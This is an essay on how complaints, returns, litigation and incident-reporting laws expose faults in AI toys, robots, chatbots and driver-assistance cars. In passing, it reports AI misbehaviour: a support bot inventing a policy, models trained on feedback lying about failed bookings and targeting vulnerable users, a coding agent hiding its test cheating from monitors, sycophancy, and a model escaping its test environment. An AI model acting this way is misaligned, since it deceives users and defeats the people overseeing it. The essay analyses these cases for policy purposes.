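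The correction seems to have worked, though. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by December, when PIRG published further findings, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

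FoloToy audited its safeguards and replaced the model at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change led to the improvement. In February 2026 two US senators wrote to the company to ask why the safeguards had failed and whether it kept transcripts of children's conversations (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). If it did, it could have searched them for the problem without waiting for a complaint or a tester.

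Publicity affected toymakers differently. A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as 3, gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers in 2025. Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again in 2026. PIRG tested only seven AI toys that year, while campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site. A group that tests a few toys once a year will miss most products and leave long gaps between checks, whereas parents collectively see every toy on the market.

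Common Sense Media found similar problems when it tested AI toys, with more than a quarter of their responses unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). That share depends on what the testers asked, so it doesn't measure how often the toys give unsuitable responses in ordinary play.

Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by November 20, 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn toys that PIRG had criticized. After a letter from more than 150 organizations and experts, Amazon later removed most AI chatbot toys for children, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling them. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, lists Miko and Curio among the brands affected, although both had done much better than Kumma in the 2025 tests.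 California has banned sales of many such toys for four years and New York for five, both starting in early 2027.

Amazon presumably had return records and customer reviews for these toys all along and may have used them, but it removed the toys straight after published tests and a public campaign. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, the removed toys included dozens that PIRG or NBC News had identified in testing.

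### Robots that move

A robot mower or a home humanoid can physically injure someone, which is much harder to overlook than a bad conversation. The owner may still not return the robot, since someone with a cut hand goes to a hospital first and may want to keep the machine as evidence. Makers hold the robots' logs, and both makers and retailers hold return records, which would show how many customers returned a robot and what reason they chose. Humane's return figures became public only through a leak.

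Injuries leave records outside the company. Consumers can report them to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees the safety of most household goods, and hospitals see some victims whether or not anyone complains. Murray and colleagues cite at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among American children aged 14 and under. Those toys are mostly ordinary ones, but a similar count could include people hurt by household robots. That count would measure danger better than returns do, if the records distinguished self-steering mowers from pushed ones.

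Hospital records would not include cases where a robot misbehaves without injuring anyone. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet from the company Ropet photographed a researcher while it was in "Minor Mode", a setting that is supposed to prevent this. An owner who trusted the setting would have no reason to look for the pictures, and so no reason to complain or return the pet.

### Leaving without a return

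Many of these products combine a device with a subscription, so a dissatisfied family can cancel the subscription and keep the device. The chatbot in Alilo's bunny costs $4.99 a month, and a parent who dislikes what it says can stop paying and keep the bunny as an ordinary toy. The seller would record no return, and the maker would see only a cancellation.

How often customers pay also affects how soon they cancel. Miko's subscription costs $14.99 a month or $99 a year. A family that pays monthly and stops using the robot in March will probably cancel within weeks, but one that paid for the year in January may not cancel until the following January. The maker could learn much earlier that the family had stopped using the robot from usage records like those that OpenAI's Codex team studied.

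A free chatbot has no subscription to cancel, so its vendor doesn't get even that sign of dissatisfaction. A user who closes the tab may have received a terrible answer or a good one that settled the matter.

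## How complaints and returns change what vendors do

A vendor that knows about a fault and its cause may still decide not to fix it. Fixing it takes engineers' time and sometimes makes the product less popular, while most of the harm may fall on people who never ask the vendor for anything.

### When a repair pays

A simple inequality describes the decision. Let *n* be the number of harmful events that a repair would prevent, *s* the share of them that surface, and *L* the cost to the vendor of each event that does, in refunds, staff time, lawsuits and lost business. A vendor that cares only about money repairs the fault if

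*n* × *s* × *L* > cost of the repair

Suppose a shopping agent has a fault that will cause 10,000 wrong orders, each costing the customer $300. Two percent of these orders lead to a complaint or return, which costs the vendor $500 each time. The vendor therefore expects to pay 10,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $100,000 if it leaves the fault in place. A repair would cost $1 million, so the vendor doesn't make it. Customers lose $3 million, three times what the repair would have cost.

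Each complaint about a $300 loss costs this vendor $500, so it isn't being stingy with the customers who complain. It leaves the fault in place because the other 98 percent of events, which no one complains about, cost it nothing.

A court or regulator could correct this by raising *L* to the harm divided by *s*, or $300 ÷ 0.02 = $15,000. The 200 events that surface would then cost the vendor $3 million, which equals the total harm to all 10,000 customers. A larger *s* would also help. The table shows what the vendor does in four cases.

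| Case | Events that surface | Cost of leaving the fault | Vendor repairs it for $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2 percent, *L* = $500 | 200 | $100,000 | No |
| *s* = 25 percent, *L* = $500 | 2,500 | $1.25 million | Yes |
| *s* = 2 percent, *L* = $15,000 | 200 | $3 million | Yes |
| *L* = $15,000, but the vendor hides complaints until *s* = 0.5 percent | 50 | $750,000 | No |

In the last case, the higher penalty gives the vendor a stronger reason to hide complaints. Halving *s* saves it only $50,000 when *L* is $500, but $1.5 million when *L* is $15,000. Raising *L* therefore works only if the vendor can't easily change *s*, or if hiding complaints is expensive. Setting the penalty also requires knowing *s*, which nobody has measured for chatbots.

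The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead some vendors to repair faults at a loss. It also treats *L* as a constant, although most complaints take a few minutes of staff time and an occasional one, like Beauchamp's post about DPD, does far more damage. Repair costs vary just as much. Restoring an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, costs much less than training a new one.

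### What published complaints did to banks

Publishing complaints should raise *L*, because other customers can read them and leave. The best test comes from banking. The CFPB, a US bureau, forwards customers' complaints to banks and publishes those about the banks it supervises, which have more than $10 billion in assets. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, examined whether depositors reacted. From 2010 to 2019, they followed 722 banks of roughly similar size, 79 of which came under the bureau's supervision at some point. Their regressions compare each bank with itself over time and adjust for its size and finances and for events that affected all banks.

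For each additional complaint in a quarter, a bank had about 0.2 percent less in uninsured deposits, the money that depositors could lose if the bank failed. This result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The number of complaints had no significant relationship with insured or total deposits. Customers reacted more to complaints they could read. When all of a bank's complaints included the customer's own description of what happened, its total deposits were about 7 percent lower than when none did.

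The complaints probably did not cause all of these withdrawals. The supervised banks held $3.2 billion in uninsured deposits on average, so 0.2 percent is more than $6 million, which is a lot for a bank to lose over one unhappy customer. Complaints probably also track other problems that depositors knew about. Jou and colleagues tested this by comparing more and less profitable banks and found no significant difference, but a profitable bank can still treat its customers badly.

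Banks with published complaints responded by paying slightly more on certificates of deposit, which lock customers' money in for a fixed period. The rate rose by 0.7 percent of itself, for example from 2 percent to about 2.014 percent. Banks also took about 1.4 days longer to answer a complaint when the customer's description of the problem was public. The researchers interpret this as more careful work, though they didn't measure whether the answers were better.

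They also didn't measure whether banks fixed the problems customers complained about. A bank that loses deposits can fix those problems or pay depositors a little more to put up with them. An AI vendor could likewise offer unhappy subscribers a free month instead of fixing the problem.

Customers can't complain about misconduct they don't know about, as Wells Fargo's fake accounts show. Between 2002 and 2016, the bank's employees used fake email addresses to open accounts without customers' consent. Complaints about the bank jumped in 2016, and the paper suggests that this helped supervisors uncover the scheme. But the scheme was about 14 years old by then, and a $185 million fine put it in the news that September. Much of the jump may have come from customers who had just read about it.

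### The Tesla Files

Companies seldom reveal how they handle complaints, but informants leaked internal Tesla files to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. In *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* ("Too dangerous for the road"), Bender, Dörner and colleagues (2023) described about 23,000 files, which included more than 2,400 complaints of cars accelerating by themselves, more than 1,500 about braking, and reports of more than 1,000 crashes. The complaints dated from 2015 to March 2022.

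Those numbers don't show how many cars were faulty. Many of the drivers who reported sudden acceleration had probably pressed the wrong pedal, as NHTSA found in most of the crashes it could check. The instructions to staff reveal more. Each entry had notes from a technical review, with a warning in bold that staff could share them with the customer only "VERBALLY", if at all. Staff were not to copy the report into an email or text message or leave it on voicemail. If they could not keep lawyers out of a case, they had to record that.

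A customer who hears an explanation over the phone has no written record of it to show a court, a regulator or another owner. A doctor in California, who said her Tesla had accelerated into two concrete posts, told the newspaper that the company never emailed her. Manfred Schon, a former Bosch employee, wrote to Tesla several times after his car braked hard on a highway and another car hit it from behind, but he got no reply. When he left the car at a service center, staff returned it weeks later and said they had found no problem.

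Tesla told Thomas Karl, a Swiss customer, in writing that his car's repeated braking was "absolutely normal" and that he should look at the manual again. In one case an employee admitted the company couldn't explain it. Karl eventually sold the car and bought a Škoda. Tesla's file listed his case as "closed", so a manager who measured success by closed cases would have counted it as a success.

Tesla did not answer Handelsblatt's 65 questions. Its lawyer accused a "disgruntled former employee" of stealing the data and demanded that the newspaper delete it. Experts at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology found no sign that the files came from anywhere but Tesla, though they could not completely rule out a professional forgery. The files contained customers' phone numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety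 complaints* (2023). Reporters contacted dozens of customers, who all confirmed the information about them in the files.

The rule about speaking rather than writing made it harder for customers to prove anything, which lowers *s* whatever the reason for the rule. The reason may have been innocent, since a technician's first guess may be wrong and an opposing lawyer could still quote it years later. The files also don't prove that Tesla hid complaints from regulators. The company did report its complaints about phantom braking when NHTSA asked for them.

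### What the courts found

Lukasz Krupski, who had worked for Tesla in Norway, gave the files to Handelsblatt and to US regulators. Tesla took legal action against him, and police raided his home and seized his devices. According to WeMoral's *Whistleblower reveals 100 Gigabytes of Tesla Files*, a Norwegian court ruled in December 2024 that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against him. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* reports damages of 150,000 kroner, or about £10,000, plus nearly 2 million kroner in legal costs. Blueprint is an advocacy group that had given Krupski a prize. The ruling concerned how Tesla treated an employee, not how it treated complaints, but employees are less likely to reveal complaints if they expect a police raid.

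In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. He and Benavides's family sued and asked Tesla for the car's record of the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from one of the car's chips. Tesla later said in court that it had the data all along.

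Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose, according to ITC.ua's *Hacker recovers Tesla's data cache from fatal 2019 crash*. A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in August 2025, more than six years after the crash. In February 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2026).

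The verdict is a rare example of a court setting *L* far above the harm attributed to the vendor. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of them (about $43 million), and added $200 million in punitive damages. The total is about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the losses, which would be the right multiple if roughly 18 percent of such harm led to payment. Jurors don't calculate damages this way, so the multiple would be right only by chance.

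Two rulings in 2026 favored Tesla. The Washington Post had sued for NHTSA's records of Tesla crashes. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the agency withhold the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions involved, because publishing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. Without the software versions, outsiders can't use Dai and colleagues' method to find out whether one release is worse than the rest.

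In October, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about whether their cars could drive themselves. The court found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Customers can still sue individually, but few will over a software package that cost several thousand dollars.

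### Contracts and chatbots that stop complaints

Some contracts discourage customers from discussing problems with a product. In 2016, NHTSA criticized an agreement Tesla had asked a customer to sign in return for a cheaper repair to a broken suspension, because it seemed to bar him from discussing the problem. Tesla replied that it had never meant to stop anyone from talking to the agency. In 2021, NHTSA told Tesla it would not accept any agreement that discouraged testers of Full Self-Driving from reporting safety concerns. A 2016 US law forbids companies from banning honest reviews in their standard contracts, but a customer who settles a lawsuit can still agree to keep quiet.

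Arbitration clauses reduce both *s* and *L*. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually without a public record, and often forbid customers from combining their claims. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have required arbitration for most disputes with US users who don't opt out within 30 days. In 2025, when a judge first approved the class action over Tesla's advertising, she excluded later buyers who had accepted Tesla's arbitration clause.

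Arbitration can also become expensive for the company, which usually pays most of the fees. In 2020, a US judge ordered the delivery firm DoorDash to arbitrate 5,010 couriers' claims separately. The fees were $1,900 per claim, or about $9.5 million in total, before anyone considered the claims. But lawyers must first find thousands of people with the same grievance, and they won't find them if users can't see the fault.

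A support chatbot can block complaints without anyone intending it. CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) estimated that 37 percent of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and cited an industry estimate that each conversation saved about 70 cents. Some chatbots recognized a dispute only if the customer used particular words. Others sent customers in circles, which the bureau called "doom loops", with no way to reach a person. One customer wrote that a chat agent had promised to open a dispute but hadn't, and that a second agent confirmed this and made the same promise, but 48 hours later there was still no dispute. The report relies on selected complaints, so it doesn't show how common these failures were, and it misses customers who gave up without complaining.

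Chatbots have become much better at conversation, which can make their wrong answers more convincing. In April 2025, some users of the coding tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support, and an AI system that signed itself "Sam" replied that this was a new policy. There was no such policy, and the logouts were caused by a bug. Because the reply presented the bug as intended behavior, it gave nobody at the company a reason to investigate. Cursor found out because users posted the reply online and said they were cancelling. A co-founder apologized, and the company began to label AI-written support emails.

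Customers still have a low opinion of AI customer service. In a survey of more than 20,000 people that the software company Qualtrics published in October 2025, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it. That was almost four times the rate for AI in general.

### Removing the complaint instead of the cause

A vendor can also reduce complaints by making errors harder to notice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 serious errors a week and users notice 10 percent of them, which produces 100 complaints. If engineers remove half of the errors, complaints fall to 50. If the model instead learns to word its answers so that users notice only 5 percent, complaints also fall to 50, but the 1,000 errors remain. The vendor can't tell from complaint counts which change occurred, and training that rewards fewer complaints will favor whichever is easier to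 learn.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described this problem on a larger scale in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, while goals that are hard to measure are neglected. One of his examples is a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe. It first does this by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating people. He expected companies that maximize profit to eventually manipulate their customers in much the same way. No one has to intend this, and each step looks like an improvement by the chosen measure.

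Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a small version of the idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to get good ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one test, the model had to book travel with a system that sometimes failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded when it hadn't, because users gave their ratings before they could find out. In another test, it learned to encourage users' harmful habits.

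The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A vendor that checked a few hundred random conversations might see only a handful of bad ones, and average ratings would look excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, sometimes helped and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

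Two later experiments support the same conclusion, though real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones, and commercial models get much more safety training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose 14 percent, even though they had told the models to stick to the facts.

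In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a coding agent that cheated on its tests and often revealed its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. When they penalized it for revealing this intention, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. They advised developers not to train against such reasoning, so that it stays useful for detection. The same advice applies to complaints. A vendor can investigate every complaint about an agent's lies without using the number of complaints as a training target, and it can separately measure lying in conversations that nobody complained about.

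Managers can make the same mistake with people. If a company rewards support staff for closing cases quickly, they will close them, as Tesla's support staff closed Karl's case.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

Customers can also press a vendor to keep a harmful trait. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn an extremely sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April, but the version it removed in August still gave sycophantic answers more than twice as often as GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test. Many users were furious. Some said they had lost a friend, and others said GPT-5 wrote worse fiction or sounded cold. About a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and they did. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

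This response to complaints was faster than almost any in the cases where market feedback exposed a fault. Users could name what they had lost, they all lost it on the same day, and many were paying $20 a month.

In the repair model, a fault costs more to repair if customers like it. If removing GPT-4o had made 50,000 subscribers leave for a year, OpenAI would have lost $12 million in revenue. Removing the model would have made financial sense only if its harm to other users cost the company more than that, and most of that harm never became known.

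The campaigners may not have been asking for flattery. Warmth and a talent for fiction are good traits, and a company can in principle provide them in a model that doesn't agree to every bad plan. Some campaigners probably understood their own needs better than OpenAI did. But a company can't tell a model's good traits from its bad ones using complaints about the whole model, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often think a chatbot that flatters them is being objective.

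In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose it, so the share among them must have been higher. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, after keeping the more sycophantic model available for another six months because customers asked for it. The company said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more ways to adjust ChatGPT's tone. It did not say whether the lawsuits had influenced the decision to retire GPT-4o.

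### Is market pressure enough?

Legal scholars have debated a similar question about ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) weighed the benefits of letting injured customers sue manufacturers against the costs, and concluded that the case for such lawsuits is weak for many widely sold products. Firms already have a reason to make products safe, because their sales may fall if customers get hurt, and many products must also meet safety regulations. Studies of cars, small aircraft and childhood vaccines had found little sign that lawsuits made them safer. The two sides and the courts also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for each dollar that reaches a victim.

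In the shopping agent example, paying 200 customers $15,000 each would transfer $3 million to them and cost more than another $3 million in legal expenses. That would be a poor bargain if the lawsuits happened. But if the threat of lawsuits led the vendor to spend $1 million on the repair, customers would have nothing to sue over. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often the threat leads vendors to make repairs.

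Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the case for product liability is easy to make. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had dismissed its effect on safety with too little evidence. They also objected to treating lawsuits only as a way to reduce accidents. They argued that a person injured by a defective product has been wronged, and that the law should give that person a way to hold the manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their skepticism was still justified.

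The two economists' argument is weaker for AI vendors than for carmakers. They limited it to products for which market forces and regulation are fairly strong, and accepted that liability may be desirable where both are weak. The argument fits a chatbot that swears at customers, since they see the fault and can leave, but not a chatbot that flatters them or a coding agent that hides skipped tests, which may even sell better.

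Liability would help less with hidden faults than this suggests, because someone has to notice the harm before suing. Lawsuits are better than complaints at finding causes, since a court can order a company to hand over records that no customer could obtain. But the family in Florida still needed a hacker to find out what the car had recorded, even though they knew from the first day that it had killed their daughter. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice may never learn that they have a reason to sue.

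## Comparison with mandatory incident reporting and recalls

A lawsuit depends on the customer to act first, but mandatory reporting requires the company to file an incident report even if no customer complains. The report is a structured account of a harmful event, with set contents and usually a legal deadline.

### From a crash to a report

NHTSA has required incident reports about driver assistance and self-driving cars since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. They apply only to the companies NHTSA names, 106 at the last count, not to drivers or dealers.

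A carmaker must report a crash to NHTSA within five calendar days of learning of it if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and an airbag inflated, someone died or went to a hospital, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. The report form covers the vehicle, the road, the damage, how the company found out and what happened. NHTSA's staff use it to decide whether to investigate. If the company later learns something important, it must send an update the following month. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day.

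The driver could put the same facts in a complaint to NHTSA, but doesn't have to send one, and may not mention that driver assistance was on.

A customer's message, a news story or a lawsuit that alleges a crash counts as "notice" and starts the five-day reporting period, even if the company hasn't yet checked what happened. A single complaint can therefore create a legal duty for a carmaker to report, whereas a chatbot vendor can usually ignore a complaint.

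Each report takes little time to produce. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that a report takes two hours of work by an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. It estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year for all companies, or about ten full-time jobs.

### The main reporting systems

| System | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
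|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Companies that NHTSA names | A crash during or just after the use of driver assistance or self-driving, if it is serious enough | Five days from notice; monthly for minor self-driving crashes |
| NHTSA's early-warning rules | Carmakers, with fuller reports from larger ones | Claims of death or injury, plus counts of complaints and warranty claims | 60 days after each quarter |
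| US consumer products (16 CFR 1115) | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information that points to a defect or risk that could seriously hurt people | 24 hours, normally after no more than ten working days of investigation |
| US medical devices (21 CFR 803) | Makers, importers and hospitals | A death, a serious injury or, for makers and importers, a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days for makers, or five working days in urgent cases; ten working days for hospitals |
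| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property | 15 days; ten for a death; two for the most widespread cases |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |

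The three older American systems use complaints in different ways. Under the early-warning rules, large carmakers count the complaints they receive about each part of the car and send NHTSA the totals. A total for collision avoidance doesn't show whether the cars braked for shadows or failed to brake for a wall. The reports are also slow, and a complaint made on January 1 may not reach the agency until the end of May.

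The consumer product rule is stricter. It lists consumers' complaints among the information a firm should study, and it treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking them with reasonable care. Comments on a return form can contain the same information. If 20 owners returned a robot mower because it cut their hands, and the company refunded them without ever reading their forms, it would have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the injuries.

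The rule for medical devices, which covers some AI software, comes closest to requiring reports of near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). It also lets anyone complain to a national authority that a company has broken the Act (Article 85). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates an amendment to the Act to July 27, 2026, and calls the delay for high-risk systems its most consequential part. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to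 AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys. The monitoring and reporting duties concern only high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect until those dates.

The right to complain isn't limited to high-risk systems, and it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, but the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't cover the transparency rules for AI systems that talk to people. A customer can therefore complain about a chatbot that pretends to be human. The Act also bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but ordinary flattery probably doesn't meet that standard.

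The EU AI Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their providers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly, so it could cover some harms from chatbots.

### The laws on frontier AI

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

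- someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

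"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.

LegiScan's *Bill Text* directs the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a reporting route for both developers and members of the public, and Cal OES now runs a confidential online portal. Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

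Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state's public-records law doesn't cover the incident reports, though officials can share them within government. Outsiders will therefore learn little from them. One reason for secrecy is that a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But it also means that a customer who sends a report can't find out whether 50 other people described the same problem.

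New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may be more useful than a shorter deadline for misbehavior that customers can't see, because the auditor can look for incidents the company missed.

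### What a customer could see

Most of the misbehavior that customers notice in AI products would not meet any of these definitions.

| What the customer sees | Would the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A support chatbot swears | No |
| A car brakes for a shadow, and nobody crashes | Not as a crash; a large maker would include any complaint in its quarterly count |
| A car using driver assistance runs a red light and crashes, and an airbag inflates | Yes, to NHTSA, within five days of learning of it |
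| A toy tells a child where to find matches | Possibly, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, as a risk of serious injury |
| A chatbot encourages a delusion, and the user dies | Possibly, to the EU's AI Office; probably not under SB 53 |
| A coding agent lies about having run its tests | Not under SB 53, unless it was deceiving its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe |

The last row matters most for misaligned behavior. SB 53 names deception, which is unusual for a reporting law, but it covers only deception of the developer, so an agent that lies to a paying customer doesn't trigger it. Customers are badly placed to see a model deceive its developer. The public can use the portal, but it mainly covers events that the public can't observe.

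Critics of the law complain that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination (CalMatters, 2025). Lawmakers had a reason to keep the definition narrow, since an office that received every report of a rude or mistaken chatbot might miss a report of a stolen model. The single NHTSA employee who had 45 seconds for each complaint faced the same problem.

But the definition also leaves out some events that a safety researcher would want to know about. KQED describes an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. When nobody is hurt, an escape like that meets the definition only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In a separate case, OpenAI and outside investigators it had let in made the details of a hack public. Mission Local reports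 that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew, and when. A regulator would probably start with that question. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

NHTSA's order has a similar gap. Owners complained about Tesla's phantom braking, but it caused no known crashes, so the order would have produced no reports about it. The Autopilot investigation, by contrast, relied mainly on crash reports and media coverage of a problem that owner complaints had mostly missed.

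### The company has to find out first

The reporting rate of a mandatory system is the product of three shares:

reporting rate = events that meet the trigger × those the company learns about × those it then reports

Fines mainly affect the last share. Two crashes in early 2024 show how low the second can be.

On February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio hit a stationary car and killed the other driver. On March 3, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in Philadelphia, and two people died. Both Mustangs were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. Ford learned of the second on April 4, when NTSB investigators called. The investigators knew about that crash only because a Pennsylvania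 police officer had asked them about BlueCruise.

At the time, companies had to report a fatal crash within one day of learning of it. This deadline made little difference in the Philadelphia crash because Ford did not learn of it for 32 days. The car started an emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford also collected data on how drivers used BlueCruise, but that data did not include whether an airbag had inflated.

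Ford therefore depended mostly on customers. It filed 35 reports about driver assistance from July 2021 to December 2025, and the NTSB could identify the source of 24. In 18 of those, the information came from the driver, the driver's representative or an owner's complaint to NHTSA. For a company like Ford, mandatory reporting largely consists of passing on complaints, so it also tends to miss incidents that people don't complain about.

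Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, asked NHTSA to close this gap. It argued that a company technically able to monitor its cars should have a duty to identify crashes as well as report them. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its rule, pointing out that "notice" already includes information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, because a broad definition of notice has no effect when the company receives no information. To solve this problem, the NTSB had recommended in April letters to NHTSA that new cars with this kind of driver assistance be required to automatically send their makers reports of reportable crashes (NTSB, 2026). Some buyers may dislike this, but the cars already send their makers plenty of other data.

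Chatbot vendors are better placed than Ford to find incidents, because conversations pass through their servers, but they still have to look. The reporting deadline in California's SB 53 runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that searches less will have less to report. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip 81 days after the model sent it. That was nine days after Anthropic discovered the tip, which would have met the law's 15-day deadline if the law had covered the event.

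### Uneven data

By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 driver-assistance crash reports under NHTSA's order, around 85 percent of the total. Nine other carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB doubts that crash rates explain the difference. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from data its cars sent. By the NTSB's figures, other companies learned of only about a quarter of theirs that way.

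Differences in how many crashes companies detect can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company's cars have 500 reportable crashes and it detects 90 percent, while another's have 1,000 and it detects 10 percent. The first files 450 reports and the second files 100, so the company with half as many crashes looks more than four times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this problem. It also warns that companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

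Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to these gaps in a letter dated June 16, 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026), which responded to a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is much safer than a human driver. The senators wrote that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that inflated an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes that required a tow, a broader category. They also wrote that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with a much older average American fleet, and counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

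If a driver takes over when the car does something dangerous but still crashes six seconds later, Tesla's safety statistics would leave out that crash because of their five-second window. The letter criticizes the window in those statistics but doesn't accuse Tesla of using it in its reports to NHTSA, which must follow the longer window.

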